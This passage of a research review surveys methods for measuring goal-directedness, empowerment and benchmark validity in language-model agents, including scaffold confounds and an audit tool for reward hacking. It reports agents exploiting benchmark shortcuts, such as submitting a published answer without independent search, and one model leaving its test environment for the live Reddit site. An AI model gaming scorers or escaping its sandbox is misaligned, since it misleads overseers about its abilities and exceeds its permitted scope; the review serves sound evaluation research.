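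The plan-and-execute results show how the measure differs from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building given towers in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

Models may also do worse on larger tasks because the conversation is longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

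The score can still be wrong in either direction. A model that makes little effort even on the subtasks gets a low prediction, which raises its goal-directedness score. A model that can do every subtask but doesn't see how they fit together gets a low score because it lacks planning ability. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a prompt reminding them that their first arrangement might not be the best. A low score could also reflect a competing goal, since developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short.

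*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on small grids where a search algorithm can find the optimal path. The model chose fewer optimal moves as grids grew larger and obstacles denser, which could reflect limited ability. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, keeps the difficulty the same. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect, although the paper didn't test for equivalence.

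Another experiment placed a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. The model succeeded in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% of runs in a matched grid without it. With about 100 runs of each, that difference is small enough to be chance.

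The paper also avoids an artefact specific to language models by counting actions over repeated runs instead of using the model's action probabilities. Once a model has finished reasoning, it gives its chosen action a probability close to 1, even if another run would lead to a different choice. Using those probabilities would make an inconsistent policy look deterministic.

### Estimating empowerment from text

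Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, also published at ICML 2026, measure control without specifying a goal. Their quantity, effective empowerment, is

$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[I(A;S_*\mid s)\right]$$

where S\* is a state a random number of steps later. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure uses the actions the model actually chooses, so it gives a deterministic model a score of 0.

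Counting states doesn't work well with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as different states. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings.
2. A contrastive network learns to identify the real later observation, once using only the present observation and once using the action as well.
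3. The estimate is the average amount by which knowing the action raises the network's score for the real later observation.

This average would equal effective empowerment if the candidates were unlimited and training were perfect. With a finite batch, leftover terms in the two scores may not cancel, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Song and colleagues validated EELMA in small gridworlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. EELMA's scores for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with direct calculations. When another language model paraphrased the observations in the gridworld, direct counting had a typical error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 for EELMA.

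This validates the estimator, but does not show that the score measures control. In the gridworld, each run's prompt specifies a goal that is not included in the estimator's input. If a model starts each run by bumping into the wall nearest its goal, the bump changes nothing but predicts where the model will go, so it can raise effective empowerment. Direct calculation from the same records has the same problem. The effect may have been small in these tests, since moves that changed nothing scored much lower than valid ones.

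Song and colleagues then applied EELMA to four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of the four domains, they report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward. With four models and no ties, a rank correlation can't fall between 0.8 and 1, so they presumably included repeated estimates for the same models. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7.

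Some high empowerment scores had little to do with the task. On the simulated Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in about 40% of runs, often for the real Reddit. Leaving gave it a wider range of later states and raised its empowerment without helping it complete its tasks.

In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, smaller models received higher agency scores than larger ones because they made many different invalid tool calls. Each call produced a different error message, which the estimator counted as a different outcome. An analyst could treat all error messages as one state and see whether the ranking reverses.

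In a further test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password and log in, which it did in 137 of 182 runs. Valid login entries had an average empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. This suggests the measure can identify when an agent gains access to more of its environment. But true mutual information can't be negative, so the negative figure is an estimation error.

### When fixed code does the work

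A language model's scaffold, the code that runs it in a loop, may also retry failed requests, remove duplicate records or submit the final answer. A benchmark can then count the scaffold's work as the model's.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Agents must collect trade records from a simulated service that returns errors, duplicates and unwanted summary rows. Claude and Kimi, two frontier models from different companies, both averaged 97.5, while a rule-based script with no language model scored 96.8. Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, received identical rewards on every seed of one task.

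The scaffold made all the decisions that the benchmark was supposed to test. The scorer was also faulty because it checked the format of the submission and the model's own report but did not compare the records with the correct ones. It gave an invented set of records the same score as the correct set, 0.987 out of 1, and gave an empty file with a well-formed report 0.648.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two faults separately by changing the scaffold, the scorer or both. The corrected scorer uses F1, which combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the model submitted. The table shows four of the seven models on one task, with five seeds for each setting.

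| Model | Original scaffold, original scorer | Model in control, original scorer | Original scaffold, F1 | Model in control, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.987 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 0.523 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Correcting only the scorer leaves all the models tied, because the scaffold still produces the same submission for each. Removing only the scaffold's help reveals differences between the models, but the uncorrected scorer measures them badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 submit equally correct records yet score 0.948 and 0.768, while Llama scores 0.523 with no correct records.

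With both changes, average scores for eight models on five tasks ranged from 0 for Llama and Qwen to 0.974 for Claude Fable 5. Llama's zero reflects a failure to submit the data rather than an inability to collect it. Llama submitted an empty file when it had to do everything itself, but it retrieved about 83% of the records in a version where the scaffold handled the final submission.

GPT-4o's average also combines two distinct outcomes. In each of 30 runs of the duplicates task, it began by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. It succeeded in all 14 runs where it eventually tried another page number and failed in all 16 where it kept repeating the request.

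One of their experiments has the same problem as Ye's locked actions. The models could retry or skip a failed request, but they never skipped one in 120 runs. The data therefore can't show how the choice affects the score, which Zhang and colleagues call "non-identified, not merely low-powered". More runs would help only if some of them included a skip.

The confound may not be limited to ComtradeBench. On τ-bench, where the scorer correctly checks the outcome, changing the scaffold moved the same model's average reward by as much as 0.267. With only 15 tasks per combination and one attempt per task, that difference could be mostly noise.

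### Tracing a score to a shortcut

A model can also get a high score by using something the benchmark accidentally makes available. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose a method called HackDetect for tracing this after a run. It requires evidence for three links:

- **Expose:** the benchmark made a shortcut available, such as a published answer or a readable test file.
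- **Exploit:** the model used it.
- **Mislead:** the scorer gave credit for the result as if the model had shown the intended ability.

A language model examines the evidence for each link and cites specific records. The method then checks that the cited records exist and match what the tested agent did, what it submitted and what the scorer credited. If the agent reads a hidden answer file but the contents don't affect its submission, the score isn't misleading.

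The size of the distortion is the difference between the score with the shortcut and the score without it:

$$G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}}$$

The second score can come from a rerun with the shortcut removed or from another defensible baseline. Without a second score, HackDetect can identify a shortcut but can't measure how much it raised the score.

In one task, a model had to produce an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts a list. It submitted a published solution with the optimal 60 comparisons and received full marks, but the record showed no independent search. Checking only whether the answer was correct would not have revealed this.

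Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They report evidence of exposures and reward hacking in 67.0% of runs on the Frontier Science benchmark and 66.7% of tasks on the AutoLab benchmark. Where they could compare scores, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00. These figures are not estimates of how often shortcuts occur across all agent benchmarks.

Shortcuts could also make a goal-directedness score too low. If a model solved the subtasks with a shortcut that wasn't available in the full task, Everitt and colleagues' method would overestimate its ability. The model would then appear to use only part of its ability on the full task, even if it was using all of it.

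### When to withhold a score

A policy that always chooses A at the start of the two-step example never reaches the second state. Giving it a score of zero for that state would treat a missing opportunity as a bad decision.

Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, build this distinction into a method for assessing AI research agents from their records. Most of its measures use the same formula:

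$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

For example, one measure is how often an agent repaired or explained an idea after evidence contradicted it. If no idea was contradicted, the measure gives no score. With one to four opportunities, the method reports the counts but leaves the result out of any average. In one run, the agent responded properly to all three contradicted ideas, but the method reported only the counts, not a perfect score.

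The caution is justified, because an agent that responds properly only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting three out of three. Five out of five is also limited evidence, since an agent that responds properly 55% of the time would have the same 5% chance of achieving it.

The rule doesn't solve every problem with missing data. Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs and found that records without the model's reasoning contain fewer opportunities on some measures, so those measures often give no score. But the experiment measure counts every experiment as an opportunity and gives credit only if the record contains a written idea or conclusion, so missing reasoning lowers the score. This probably explains why Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 on that measure in one benchmark, compared with 0.29 to 0.51 for five other models.

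Withholding scores can also make averages misleading. On the same benchmark, Claude Fable 5's score of 0.60 for revising ideas came from only one of its ten runs. Unfinished runs can cause a related problem if they are common. Everitt and colleagues exclude runs that don't finish within a step limit, which can make a model look better. Zhang and colleagues give zero when a model submits nothing, which can hide what the model achieved before the end.

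### Which checks transfer from small MDPs?

| Check in a small MDP | Equivalent for a language-model agent | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| No-control twin | Run the scaffold with a simple script in place of the model | Yes, for detecting work done by the scaffold |
| Planted signal | Score correct, empty and invented submissions, or test an estimator in a small game | Yes |
| Irrelevant change to the environment | Rotate a grid or paraphrase an observation | Yes, if the difficulty stays the same |
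| Forced actions | Restore a saved environment and conversation, then replace a tool call | Only if the researcher can restore both |
| Shuffled actions within a state | Group similar texts first | Only with an additional assumption about similarity |
| Comparison with the optimal policy | Predict performance from subtasks | Only as an estimate |
| Retraining after a change | Train the language model again | Rarely practical |

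Researchers should run the script before interpreting differences between models. In ComtradeBench, Claude and Kimi added only 0.7 points to the script's score of 96.8. Comparison with a script can't show that a model lacks control in general, because the model might make more decisions in another scaffold.

Forcing actions is harder with a language-model agent than in a gridworld because the conversation is part of the state. If a researcher restores a database but leaves the model's earlier messages in place, the model may respond to events that the restoration undid. Researchers can't restore a live website, since other people may have changed it in the meantime.

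Shuffling has a different problem because long conversations almost never repeat exactly, so each state usually contains only one action and there is nothing to shuffle. Grouping similar conversations puts more data in each state, but may combine situations that call for different actions. A difference between the situations could then look like an effect of the action.

Thirty runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash all sample the same trained policy, so they can't show whether its training method generally produces goal-directed models.

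Changing the prompt partly substitutes for retraining. If a researcher tells a model that an action now has a different effect and the model changes its choice, this shows that the model can adapt within a conversation, but Kenton and colleagues' test also covers adaptation through retraining.
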